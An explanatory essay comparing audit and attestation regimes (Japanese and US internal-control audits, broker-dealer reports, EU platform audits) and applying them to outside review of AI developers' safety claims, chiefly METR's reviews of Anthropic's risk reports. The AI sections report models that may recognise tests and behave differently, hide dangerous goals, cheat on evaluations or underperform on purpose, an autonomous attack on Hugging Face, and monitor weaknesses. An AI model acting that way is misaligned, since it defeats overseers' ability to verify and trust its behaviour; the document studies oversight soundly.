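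Suppose a company has to report its factory's emissions. In an attestation engagement, the company adds up its fuel bills, gets 9,000 tonnes, and asks a practitioner whether that figure is fairly stated. In a direct engagement, the company publishes no figure, and the practitioner collects the fuel bills and reports 9,400 tonnes. The extra 400 tonnes might come from a diesel generator that the company forgot in the first case. A good practitioner might also notice the generator in an attestation engagement, but only by looking beyond the bills the company added up.

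"Direct" has two meanings here. In a direct engagement, the practitioner is the first to measure the subject matter, while a direct opinion is about the subject matter itself. US auditors of ICFR give a direct opinion, but management must assess the controls first, so the audit is an attestation engagement as ISAE 3000 defines it.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants added direct engagements to its attestation standards in 2020. Until then, according to EY (2020), the standards permitted only examinations based on a company's assertion. Under the new standard, SSAE No. 21, the company does not have to measure the subject matter (AICPA, 2020). The standard applies to reports dated on or after June 15, 2022, though practitioners could adopt it earlier. It does not govern ICFR audits of listed companies.

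Tracy Harding, who chaired the board that wrote SSAE No. 21, told the Journal of Accountancy that a company would not have to spend resources on measuring. Harding expected demand to come from the growing range and complexity of nonfinancial matters. Leaving the measuring to the practitioner makes sense for a company that needs an answer once and has nobody who can produce it, but it means only one party has examined the facts. The Minnesota accountants' society, MNCPA, notes that the practitioner must be independent of the company in both kinds of engagement, but an independent practitioner can still make arithmetic errors. In an attestation engagement, those errors would go unnoticed only if both the company and the practitioner missed them.

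### Japan's opinion on management's report

Japan passed its law on ICFR in June 2006 and applied it to fiscal years starting on or after April 1, 2008. Managers of listed companies assess their controls and publish an Internal Control Report, and the firm that audits the accounts also audits this report. The standards come from the Business Accounting Council, which advises Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency.

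The English translation of the standards, the Business Accounting Council's *On the Revision of the Standards and Practice Standards for Management Assessment* (2011), explains that the auditor gives an opinion on whether management's report fairly states the results of its assessment. Auditors directly evaluate only the controls that management's assertions concern.

The council published the first version in February 2007, two months after US regulators had proposed dropping the opinion on management's assessment. It had studied the American experience and wanted to avoid excessive costs for companies and auditors, so it told them to start from the largest risks, as the Americans were about to do. It kept the opinion on management's assessment and decided against "direct reporting", its term for a direct opinion on the controls. US regulators were also trying to save money, but they kept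 the direct opinion and dropped the other.

This is puzzling because the two opinions required the same work under AS2. The explanation is that management's assessment covers less of the company in Japan than it did in the US. US managers had to consider every significant account, and both American opinions covered all of ICFR. Japanese managers can leave large parts of a group out of their detailed testing, and an auditor giving an opinion on their report can mostly leave those parts out too.

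A hypothetical group has ¥90 billion of sales: ¥40 billion at the parent company, ¥22 billion at subsidiary A, and the rest at subsidiaries B, C and D. The Japanese standards suggest that management select units, largest first, until they account for about two thirds of sales, provided that controls over the group as a whole are good. The parent and A account for 69%, so management can stop there. At those two it examines the processes behind the accounts closest to the business, which for an ordinary company are sales, receivables and inventory. It must also examine any other process in the group that is important enough, for example because it involves risky transactions or large estimates.

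The 2011 revision allowed management to narrow the scope of testing further. If A's controls were effective last year and have not changed significantly, and A is not one of the group's core companies, management can skip detailed testing of A this year. Detailed testing might then cover only the parent, which has 44% of sales. Management still needs to assess group-wide controls, such as the board's oversight, nearly everywhere.

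### What the Japanese auditor must test

The auditor has to base the opinion on evidence the auditor has obtained, so reading management's files is not enough. For each key control that management assessed, the auditor needs evidence that it protects the accounts against particular errors, such as recording a sale that never happened. The auditor must also judge whether management picked the right key controls. Within the parent and subsidiary A, this is close to what an American auditor would do. The auditor can reuse some of management's samples and results, as in the United States.

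An American auditor who thinks Subsidiary B might be recording revenue early can test its controls, but a Japanese auditor has to evaluate whether management was reasonable to leave B out of its assessment. If the omission was unreasonable, the auditor usually gets management to extend the assessment. There may be no time for that at year-end, so the standards advise the auditor and management to discuss scope beforehand. An auditor who disagrees with management about B can still issue a qualified or adverse opinion.

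The Japanese opinion covers more than the American opinion on management's assessment did. The Internal Control Report gives the scope of the assessment, the reasons for it, an outline of the procedures and the conclusion. The auditor can object to the scope, the procedures or the results. In one example from the standards, management correctly admits a material weakness but inappropriately describes the repairs it made after year-end, and the auditor gives a qualified opinion. Readers could not infer all this from a direct opinion, so the argument that the opinion on management's report is redundant is weaker in Japan.

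Under a note in the standards, auditors need not specifically verify management's methods unless they use management's results. An auditor could therefore approve a report that outlines management's procedures without having closely examined how well management carried them out.

Management can also report that its controls are ineffective and receive an unqualified opinion if it describes the weakness fairly. The auditor must then add a paragraph about the weakness and its effect on the audit of the accounts. Under AS2, the auditor at least gave an adverse opinion on the controls alongside the favourable one.

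### The debate in 2022 and 2023

By 2022 some companies had disclosed material weaknesses in areas that management had never assessed. Others had reported effective controls and later corrected the report without explaining why. The Business Accounting Council's internal control committee began discussing reforms in October. The Financial Services Agency's *事務局資料* (2022), a secretariat paper for the November meeting, summarised the arguments.

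One suggestion was to switch to direct reporting and have auditors use what they had already learned about the controls from auditing the accounts. The opposing view was that direct reporting had drawbacks that needed careful study, and that audit firms lacked the staff for it. The paper also recorded a complaint that an unqualified opinion was hard to understand when the report it covered disclosed a material weakness.

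The secretariat then asked whether auditors should give their own evaluation of the controls in addition to their opinion on management's report. This was essentially the two-opinion design of AS2, which the United States had abandoned fifteen years earlier. It would have addressed the complaint about clarity but raised the staffing problem if auditors had to look beyond the scope management had chosen.

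The Business Accounting Council's *財務報告に係る内部統制の評価及び監査の基準並びに財務報告に係る内部統制の評価及び監査に関する実施基準の改訂について（公開草案）* (2022), the committee's December draft, listed direct reporting among the medium- to long-term issues that needed further study, possibly including changes to the law. The draft concentrated on the scope of management's assessment. It said that management should not apply the two-thirds figure or the three accounts mechanically, and should consider how long a unit has been left out of scope. Auditors should use what they have learned from auditing the financial statements when they judge the scope. If they find a deficiency outside it, they should consider what that implies for management's assessment.

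The Financial Services Agency published the comments it received on the draft, with its replies, in April 2023 (*コメントの概要及びコメントに対する考え方*, 2023). One commenter thought the audits had become as hollow as management's assessments and that the draft blamed only management. The agency replied that the committee had also discussed the auditors' role, and pointed to the list of longer-term issues.

Another commenter doubted that direct reporting would change much, because American managers assess their controls and their auditors can use that work, much as Japanese auditors can. If management made no assessment, the commenter argued, the auditor would have to do all the testing, which would be expensive. The commenter wanted the agency to establish what direct reporting was, and how it would differ from the existing system, before debating whether to adopt it. The agency noted the opinion without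 answering it. The commenter was right that auditors can use management's work, but overlooked that a direct opinion on the whole of ICFR would require the auditor to decide what to test at subsidiary B, whatever management had decided.

The Japan Foreign Trade Council (2023), which represents trading companies, argued that widening the scope of management's assessment would not reduce corrections. It cited the agency's figure that 20–30% of corrected reports involved weaknesses outside the scope. Since the scope covers about two thirds of sales, the council argued, weaknesses came to light at much the same rate inside and outside it.

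If management had looked at the other third and found some of the weaknesses there in time, there would have been fewer corrections, so that conclusion does not follow. But a wider scope can achieve only so much, because weaknesses inside the scope accounted for the other 70–80% of corrected reports. Management should have assessed those areas, and the auditor should have examined them. A direct opinion would help there only if it also made auditors test differently.

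The revised standards took effect for fiscal years starting on or after April 1, 2024, and the argument has continued, including in Nakamura's *Adoption of Direct Reporting in Japan* (2024). Machida, an accounting professor at Aoyama Gakuin University studying the revision's effects, reports strong support among auditors for direct reporting and a wider scope. As in the American debate, auditors would be paid for the additional work. Smaller companies still find the existing system expensive, and large ones see little use in it beyond complying with the law.

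Auditors have not always used their powers. The inspection findings that the Financial Services Agency (2026) published in July include audits of ICFR in which the auditor did not examine whether the scope was adequate. This omission is serious in the Japanese system because the check on scope is the main protection against management assessing the wrong areas.

### Counting weaknesses in Japan and the United States

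Between June 2009 and May 2010, the first full year of reporting, 3,785 Japanese companies filed internal control reports and 92 of them (2.4%) disclosed a material weakness, according to the Financial Services Agency's *内部統制報告書提出状況（21年６月～22年５月受理分）* (2010). Another eight first reported effective controls and then corrected their reports, which brings the share to 2.6%. In the first American year, 15.7% of managements reported ineffective controls. Managements' reports are the right ones to compare, not auditors' opinions, because a Japanese auditor can give an unqualified opinion on a report that admits a weakness.

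It is tempting to conclude that auditors who give an opinion on management's report find far fewer weaknesses. The form of the opinion may have contributed, but several other differences could explain much of the gap:

- Japan sets a higher threshold. The Japanese text defines a material weakness as a deficiency with a high likelihood of materially affecting financial reporting, while AS2 required only more than a remote likelihood. A deficiency with, say, a one-in-four chance of letting a material error through would count in the United States and probably not in Japan.
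- Japanese managers tested less of the company in detail, so they had fewer places to find a weakness.
- Japanese companies had longer to prepare. They had the standards more than a year before the first fiscal year covered by the rules began, and could learn from American mistakes. American companies had only about five months between the SEC's approval of AS2 and the first year-ends it covered.

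The Japanese rules covered listed companies of every size, while the first American reports came from larger ones. Small companies tend to have weaker controls, so this difference should have raised the Japanese rate rather than lowered it.

Embarrassment might also have mattered, because the original Japanese term for a material weakness suggested that the company itself was defective. In 2011 the council replaced it with a phrase meaning roughly "an important deficiency that should be disclosed", without changing the definition. Managers who dislike the label have a reason to grade a problem leniently under either form of opinion, but they can do so more easily when the threshold for a material weakness is high.

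The eight corrections are also hard to interpret. They show that some favourable reports were wrong, but a company usually corrects its report only after something else has gone wrong, such as an error in its accounts. Weaknesses that never led to an error would not appear in the figures.

### Broker-dealers' compliance reports

The system for American broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, begins with the company's statements but avoids the odd result in Japan. SEC rules require broker-dealers to hold enough capital, and those that keep customers' money must set some aside in a reserve. A broker-dealer subject to the customer protection rule files a yearly compliance report on these obligations. An auditor examines certain statements in the report under the PCAOB's *Attestation Standard No. 1* (2013), which applies to fiscal years ending on or after June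 1, 2014.

The PCAOB requires a broker-dealer's auditor to modify the report if a material weakness existed at any time during the year or at its end, even if the firm accurately admits the weakness. For example, a firm might admit that nobody checked the calculation of its customer reserve for three months, and that this was a material weakness. The auditor's report would be favourable if it only had to cover whether the admission was accurate, but under the PCAOB's requirement the auditor must modify it. The auditor must also modify the report if the firm broke the capital or reserve rule at year-end, if the figures behind its claim of compliance did not come from its books, or if something restricted the examination.

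A listed company that repairs a control in October can still get a clean opinion at year-end, but the phrase "at any time during the year" means a broker-dealer would have to account for the earlier months. The stricter rule suits the risk, because customers could lose money on any day the reserve is short.

This system can rely on the company's statements partly because the rules are so specific. The PCAOB defines a deficiency as a control that does not let staff prevent or detect, in good time, a breach of particular rules on capital, customer protection, counts of securities and account statements. The auditor can recalculate the firm's capital and use the result to check both whether the firm complied and whether its statement is correct. It therefore makes little difference which of the two the auditor reports on.

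Firms that claim an exemption from the customer protection rule file a shorter exemption report. According to CAQ (2014), the auditor only reviews the statements in it. A review gives less assurance than an examination, which is reasonable for a firm that keeps no customer assets. But the exemption claim is important, because a firm that claimed it wrongly would avoid the examination.

### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

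The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes closer to a direct engagement. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission's detailed rules require the auditor to reach a separate conclusion on each obligation, with reasonable assurance. Each conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor concludes whether the platform complied, and the platform does not have to publish its own claim of compliance first.

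Some duties are easy to audit directly. A platform must keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows, and each one must stay there for a year after it last appears. An auditor can draw 200 advertisements from the platform's internal records and look for them in the archive. If 30 are missing, the platform's own assessment hardly matters.

Article 34 is much harder to audit. It requires platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, such as harm to children or to elections. Because the obligation is to carry out an evaluation, the auditor has to reach a conclusion on management's process, which American auditors of ICFR never had to do in a separate opinion. The Act has no test of diligence comparable to the COSO framework or a capital ratio.

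Suppose a video platform gives a low rating to the risk that its recommendations harm teenagers. It has interviewed specialists, studied a sample of accounts and written everything down, but the sample happened to miss the worst cases. The rating is wrong, yet the auditor could reasonably conclude that the platform was diligent. The next article, on reducing risks, partly guards against this by requiring measures that are effective as well as reasonable and proportionate. An auditor who tests those measures might discover the harm that the assessment missed, but not if the auditor tests only measures for risks the platform rated as high.

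An auditor without clear criteria has three options, none of them very good. The auditor could adopt the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance, which the Commission's rules require the platform to provide. This gives definite answers but lets the company help set the standard it is judged by. American auditors of ICFR also use management's framework, but the company did not write that framework. The auditor could instead set a benchmark, but then two auditors might reach opposite conclusions about the same conduct. The Act also lets an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion explain why, which is honest but leaves the public without an answer about the most important duties.

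### When each form suits

The systems combine the same few elements differently. The last column of the table shows whether a company that accurately admits to a serious failure can still get a clean opinion.

| Audit | Who measures first | What the conclusion is about | Clean opinion after an accurate admission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICFR in Japan | Management | Management's report | Yes |
| ICFR in the United States since 2007 | Management | The controls | No |
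| US broker-dealers' compliance reports | The firm | The firm's statements | No |
| Platforms under the Digital Services Act | The auditor, sometimes with the platform's benchmarks | Compliance with each duty | No |
| Direct examination under SSAE No. 21 | The practitioner | The matter itself | No |

The broker-dealer rules show that an audit can start from the company's statements without leading to a clean opinion when the company admits a failure. Regulators can tie the auditor's report to the failure itself. Japan therefore does not need to adopt direct reporting to resolve its difficulty with clarity, since a smaller change to the opinion would be enough.

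Companies know far more than their auditors in all these systems, so there is good reason to make them measure first. Japanese managers know which subsidiary has a new accountant, and a platform's engineers know what its recommendation software favours. But a company can use that knowledge to steer an auditor away from problems. An auditor confined to the company's statement is poorly placed to find them, as the Japanese cases that fell outside the scope of management's assessment suggest. Letting the auditor reach a conclusion directly on the facts helps only if the auditor can get at them, so the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to give auditors access to data and premises and to answer their questions.

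The choice between auditing a company's statement and auditing the facts matters less when the criteria are precise, as with the broker-dealer's capital. Vague criteria cause trouble for both kinds of audit, but a company's statement at least gives the auditor a specific claim to test, such as a platform's claim that it removed 95% of reported threats within a day. An auditor who instead has to decide whether the platform was "diligent" may end up relying on the platform's benchmarks anyway, but less openly.

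The audited company normally pays in all these systems, so who pays cannot explain why they differ. Whether the company pays for one measurement or two matters more. Under SSAE No. 21, a company can save money by not measuring at all. A listed company has to assess its controls anyway, so its savings depend on how much of that work the auditor can reuse and how much of the company the auditor can leave unexamined. Japan saved money by having the auditor examine less of the company, at the risk that nobody would look at subsidiary B.

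## How outsiders check AI developers' safety claims

The criteria for judging whether an AI model is safe are even vaguer than those in the Digital Services Act, and AI developers mostly write their own. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out the risks they will assess, the thresholds that matter and the safeguards they will apply. Developers also publish conclusions, such as that a new model poses low risk.

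Brundage et al. (2026) warned in January that outsiders had no reliable way to verify leading developers' safety and security claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators see much more, though largely on terms the companies set.

### The process, the claim and the model

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test every new model for the ability to break into a company's network and, if the model can do this, to add a filter that blocks requests for it. The developer runs the test, adds the filter and announces that the risk of cyberattacks is low. An outsider could check the process, meaning whether the developer ran the test and added the filter. The outsider could also check the announced conclusion that the risk is low, or examine the reality by finding out what the model can do and whether the filter works.

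As at the company with the monthly bank reconciliation, a developer that followed its framework exactly might still be wrong about the risk, because it gave the model two hours for a task that takes two days. A developer might also skip its test and be right about the risk only because the model happens to be poor at hacking.

The comparison with internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is slightly inexact, because an ICFR opinion covers only the controls, while a claim that an AI model's risk is low covers both the model's danger and its safeguards. A weak model with no filter and a strong model with an excellent filter could both be low-risk, so an outsider who tests only the model or only the filter may not have checked the claim.

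Safeguards can also fail for a long time before anyone notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". An accountant would call the gap a deficiency in operation. Checking Anthropic's reasoning would not have revealed it if that reasoning assumed the classifiers were running.

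### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2025 it reviewed an Anthropic report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model tampering with its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

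METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic supplied the report with and without redactions, an internal team's review of it, sample data from earlier tests, and interviews with key employees. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's opinion would depend on. This resembles the letter in which management confirms certain facts to its auditor. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

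METR graded each major claim on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. It agreed with the overall conclusion "based on the evidence and reasoning presented in the report", so it was mainly reporting that Anthropic's argument held up. METR had measured the abilities of several Claude models before, but did not do so for this review.

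METR disclosed that an earlier version of its review had listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine and three, mostly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. Under AS2, management could likewise change its conclusion after hearing from the auditor. Such revisions improve the report, but readers normally cannot tell how much the reviewer had to correct.

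Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR again saw the unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more critical:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |
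| Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of dangerous goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Its limits make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring | Significant issues | Agree |

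The third and fourth rows show why a reviewer has to separate what a developer found from what is true. METR agreed that Anthropic's tests had found no dangerous goals, but was unsure whether the tests would have found them if the model had any. It was concerned that the model might recognise a test and behave differently, and that Anthropic had not studied this deeply enough.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic offered little evidence of what the model could not do, relying mainly on a small survey of its own employees. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It would have been less confident without that record, so its opinion did not depend entirely on Anthropic's case.

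Some of the most useful exchanges were private. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for anything that rewarded models for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had then checked whether those were more worrying than the rest. This and other information led METR to downgrade an objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's abilities. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes. An auditor who finds an error in a sample also suspects that there are others, but can then draw a larger sample.

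Revisions to Anthropic's report made the result of METR's review harder to follow. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the report as it stood on February 11 and of a version it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to change the public text to resemble the later version and promised another review if any changes affected its opinion.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of another Anthropic report. The section covered the risk that Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. Anthropic rated this risk very low. METR agreed with the rating but thought the report did not adequately support it, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

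The main problem was another survey of how employees used the model. METR criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The sample size matters because, if one employee in ten would have said that the model could do their research, a survey of 15 would have about a 21% chance of including none of them.

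METR formed its own view from other evidence, including its tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. This resembles the case where management tests nothing and correctly reports "effective". Under AS2 that led to a disclaimer, but METR told readers that the conclusion was right and that Anthropic's evidence for it was poor. A single opinion on the risk would have hidden the poor evidence, which matters because Anthropic might rely on the same kind of survey for a more capable model.

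The updated version of METR's review (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document describing the company's position as of July 15, in August. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections anyway, with very different access for each.

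Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of it or veto publication but did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes in response to its comments.

METR had eleven weeks for the section on automated research, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

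Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

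The public sentence was defensible because 1.97 is less than two, but it was more reassuring than the private estimate justified. Someone who reviewed only the public report could not have discovered this.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a developer is supposed to act when a threshold is crossed, a mistake about the crossing matters even when the developer is right about the risk.

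On the same day, METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of METR's team thought the rate on well-specified tasks was about twice what it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. AP (2026) reported more simply, and with much more certainty than METR, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

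METR went beyond reviewing Anthropic's argument by doing its own analysis and reaching its own figure. But it worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with its staff. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. In an auditor's terms, METR questioned staff and inspected documents but did not perform the control again.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its framework. Her statement does not conflict with the review, because she was reading her colleagues' October findings and the review concerned July's models.

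Readers could check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

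### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI distinguishes between outsiders who run their own evaluations and outsiders who review its methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Repeating that training would have taken a lot of computing power, so having outsiders review the method was a reasonable substitute. But a reviewer cannot easily tell whether OpenAI trained the dangerous version as hard as a determined attacker would.

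OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards such a case would have to cover, from isolated environments during research to monitoring after release.

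No outsider seems to have published a review of an OpenAI safety case yet. A reviewer's job would be much like METR's at Anthropic, because a safety case is also an argument the developer writes about itself.

OpenAI's main step in late 2026 was to bring outsiders into the company. In September, after details emerged of its autonomous systems' attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations to evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

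Critics thought the assessors had much less access than promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI had not approved in advance contacted Apollo, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

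That restriction could cause assessors to miss problems. The pump company's auditor knew where to look partly because of a clerk's casual remark. An assessor who can speak freely only to approved employees will hear fewer remarks like that, and employees may be more guarded if they know that the company will join the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other staff and could get formal statements about things they had learned informally. It expects to give assessors deeper access over time.

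OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles it set for its assessors in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit. But if assessors reported only the problems that remained after the repairs, readers would not learn how the repaired ones got past OpenAI's own checks.

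METR has also tried writing the risk assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. METR used internal models and non-public data to assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would start operating without permission. It assessed each company over four weeks instead of assessing one model at a time, so the result did not go out of date when a company replaced a model. Writing the assessment also let METR choose the questions, which it could not do when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

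### Testing the models

Outsiders have tested models directly for longer than they have reviewed developers' reports. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had worked with it to test its models. Outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Testing early versions gives assessors more time, but their findings may not hold for the model that customers get.

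Government testers have found flaws that a review of the developer's paperwork would probably have missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had discovered two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Together they could have let an attacker take over the agent's session, and the institute's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

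It is much harder to show that a model cannot do something than to show that it can. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without more hard tasks. METR thought the model probably still could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

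By September METR was relying even more on the developer. Its assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, drew primarily on Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee, and what METR already knew about earlier models. METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. METR had started with direct testing but now mostly reviewed the company's data, because the model had become too capable for the tests METR could run quickly.

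Testers need the developer's assurances even when they run their own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. METR also had access to the model's reasoning, without which it would have had only the scores. It used AI to read this reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The reasoning also suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

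Some tests look for bad intentions instead of abilities. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, for strategic deception and sabotage. Apollo compared the model with earlier models and with its own pre-release versions. Outsiders can also test safeguards. METR has tried to find weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, which is the closest equivalent to an auditor's test of controls.

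### What each kind of check can miss

A reviewer starts from the evidence the developer chose. METR could tell that Anthropic's survey was weak, but not what a better survey would have found. It could object to Anthropic's account of eight or nine ways a model might cause harm, but was less likely to think of one that Anthropic had missed. An auditor who works from management's list of risks faces the same limits.

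A tester can discover something the developer never considered, but has little time. Testing is also much better at refuting a claim that the risk is low than at confirming it, because one success proves that a model can do something, while a hundred failures may only mean that the tester lacked the right tools or enough patience.

The same is true of safeguards. Suppose a filter lets through one dangerous request in 200. A tester who tries 300 has about a 22% chance of seeing no failures. If the public makes a million such requests, about 5,000 will get through. Auditors also rely on samples, but the pump company sends out only 12,000 invoices a year, and its customers aren't trying to find the ones that go unchecked.

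A model that recognises when it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use. This affects both kinds of check, because the tester runs tests and the reviewer relies on the developer's tests. People also behave better when someone is watching, so auditors inspect records from the whole year as well as observing for an afternoon. Records of a model's behaviour in real use could serve the same purpose, but developers hold most of them, so a tester who has only the model cannot examine them.

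METR's autumn work at Anthropic seems better than either a review of the report or a short test, because METR could compare the public claim with private data, question the people who produced the data, and calculate its own answer. The work would have been even stronger if METR had also tried the unreleased models.

### Where the accounting comparison breaks down

The biggest difference from financial auditing is that AI developers' safety claims have no agreed standard to be checked against. Auditors and managers both use the COSO framework, which neither of them wrote, and "material weakness" has a fixed definition. AI developers write their own frameworks and decide what "low" means. AS2 barred management from writing "very effective", and "very low but not negligible" is just as subjective. Two reviewers could both agree with that description of a risk even if one meant a chance of one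 in 50 and the other one in 10,000.

METR noticed that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a limit, it is hard to say which test result would have shown that Anthropic was wrong. There is also no standard for the evaluators' own work, as OpenAI pointed out when NPR asked about its embedded assessors.

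AI models also change faster than a company's financial controls. An opinion on ICFR covers only December 31, but a bank reconciliation in March will usually work much as it did in December. METR's review of the automated research section appeared 16 weeks after the date Anthropic's report described. By then, Anthropic had built a more capable model, which METR had already assessed.

Apart from what new laws may require, access depends on the developer's consent. The terms that Anthropic gave METR varied a good deal within a few months:

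| METR's work, 2026 | What METR relied on | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly Anthropic's data; ten business days of testing | Edit it, subject to METR's approval |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal report | Redact it or veto publication |
| Review and assessment of automated research, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |

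On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were starting to receive employee-like access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the six-person team can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic has no veto over their published analysis. These are much better terms, but Anthropic could still withdraw them. A developer that shuts out METR would mainly face embarrassment, whereas a large listed company must by law have its controls audited, and its auditor will disclaim an opinion if the company shuts it out.

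*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) also argues that METR is not independent. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic. The criticism is fair but incomplete. The announcement of October 15, a month later, did not remove those ties, but Anthropic does not pay METR, while every listed company pays its auditor. METR also published a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's own, which is some evidence that it can disagree with the company.

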